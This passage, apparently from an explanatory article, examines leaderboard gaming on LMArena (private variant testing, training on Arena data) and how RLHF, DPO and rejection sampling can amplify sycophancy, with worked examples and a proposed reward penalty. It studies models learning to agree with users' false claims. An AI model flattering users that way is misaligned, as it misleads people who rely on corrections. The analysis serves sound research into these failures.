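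A company can also tune for votes by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Part of the benefit of this practice is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 6 points, roughly the error after 3,000 votes, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of decisive votes. LMArena also disputes a figure of over 100 points, saying it came from a simulation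 in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

The rest of the benefit comes from real differences in how much voters like each version. LMArena considers it a good thing that its site helps companies find their best models. But voters' judgment of which version is best depends partly on length and formatting. Picking the winner from many versions works like rejection sampling, with voters in place of a reward model.

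LMArena promised to state openly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer tests more than ten at once, LMArena will also mark the published model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

**Training on Arena data.** Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from the site. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data, keeping the rest of the setup the same. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses against those of Llama 3.1 8B:

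| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Such training could help partly because Arena's prompts repeat. 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

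LMArena objects that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so it doesn't show that a model would do better with Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues had already addressed this objection by noting that Arena-Hard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on existing models and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, just as the link between hearts and quality didn't hold after training for hearts.

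The experiment also used SFT, not RLHF or DPO, so it doesn't test what a model learns from votes. It shows little harm, since the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU. MMLU tests something quite different from conversation, so a model could become a better chatbot without scoring higher on it.

### How preference training can amplify agreement

Pairwise comparisons can also lead to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that, in one of Anthropic's public datasets, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models fitted to such choices sometimes made responses less truthful, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

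Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that don't. Let *s* be the share of the reference model's responses that agree. From the formula for RLHF's best policy, it follows that training changes this share by

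$$\frac{s(1-s)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) among agreeing responses, *m*₀ is the average among the others, and *Z* is the average over all responses. Agreement becomes more common if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀ and less common if it is smaller. In theory, the same holds for DPO.

Suppose a user wrongly insists that the smell of nail polish remover means the sourdough starter is dead. If people choose a response that agrees over one that corrects the mistake 55% of the time, and all responses of each type have the same reward, the gap between the two rewards is only 0.2. Training would then have these effects:

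| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |

As in the Pell Grant example, a low β greatly magnifies users' preference. The effect is small when the model almost never agrees with the mistake before training, because there are few agreeing responses to reinforce. If users preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time instead of 55%, training at β = 0.1 would reduce the model's rate of agreement from 40% to 8%.

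Rejection sampling can have the same effect. If 40% of responses agree with the user and all of them score higher than the corrections, the highest-scoring of four responses will agree 87% of the time. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still make agreement more common. For example, if every correction scores 1.0, while nine out of ten agreeing responses score 0.5 and the tenth scores 1.5, the agreeing responses average only 0.6. Training at β = 1 reduces agreement from 40% to 32% of responses, but training at β = 0.1 raises it from 40% to 91%, because the model then mostly produces the agreeing responses that score 1.5. A developer who checks only average scores, or tests only at a high β, would miss this increase.

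Shapira and colleagues also measured reward gaps with several models and datasets, in some cases after adding a bias toward agreement. Gaps in favor of agreement were common, and their direction predicted whether training made the model more or less sycophantic.

Preference training doesn't always cause sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing AI models, stresses that whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) derives sycophancy from human feedback, but it assumes that the feedback favors agreement, so it can't show how often real feedback does.

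Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. They calculate the penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before training while changing the policy RLHF would have produced as little as possible. In the sourdough example, the penalty would be 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 40%, so the chatbot is no more willing to correct people than it was before training.

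The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Developers therefore need a way to identify false claims, which is easier for arithmetic than for relationship advice. Measuring sycophancy is difficult for the same reason. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends using questions with known answers, varying the user's stated opinion, and scoring agreement and correctness separately. With this method, a polite reply that acknowledges the user's view without endorsing it doesn't count as sycophancy.
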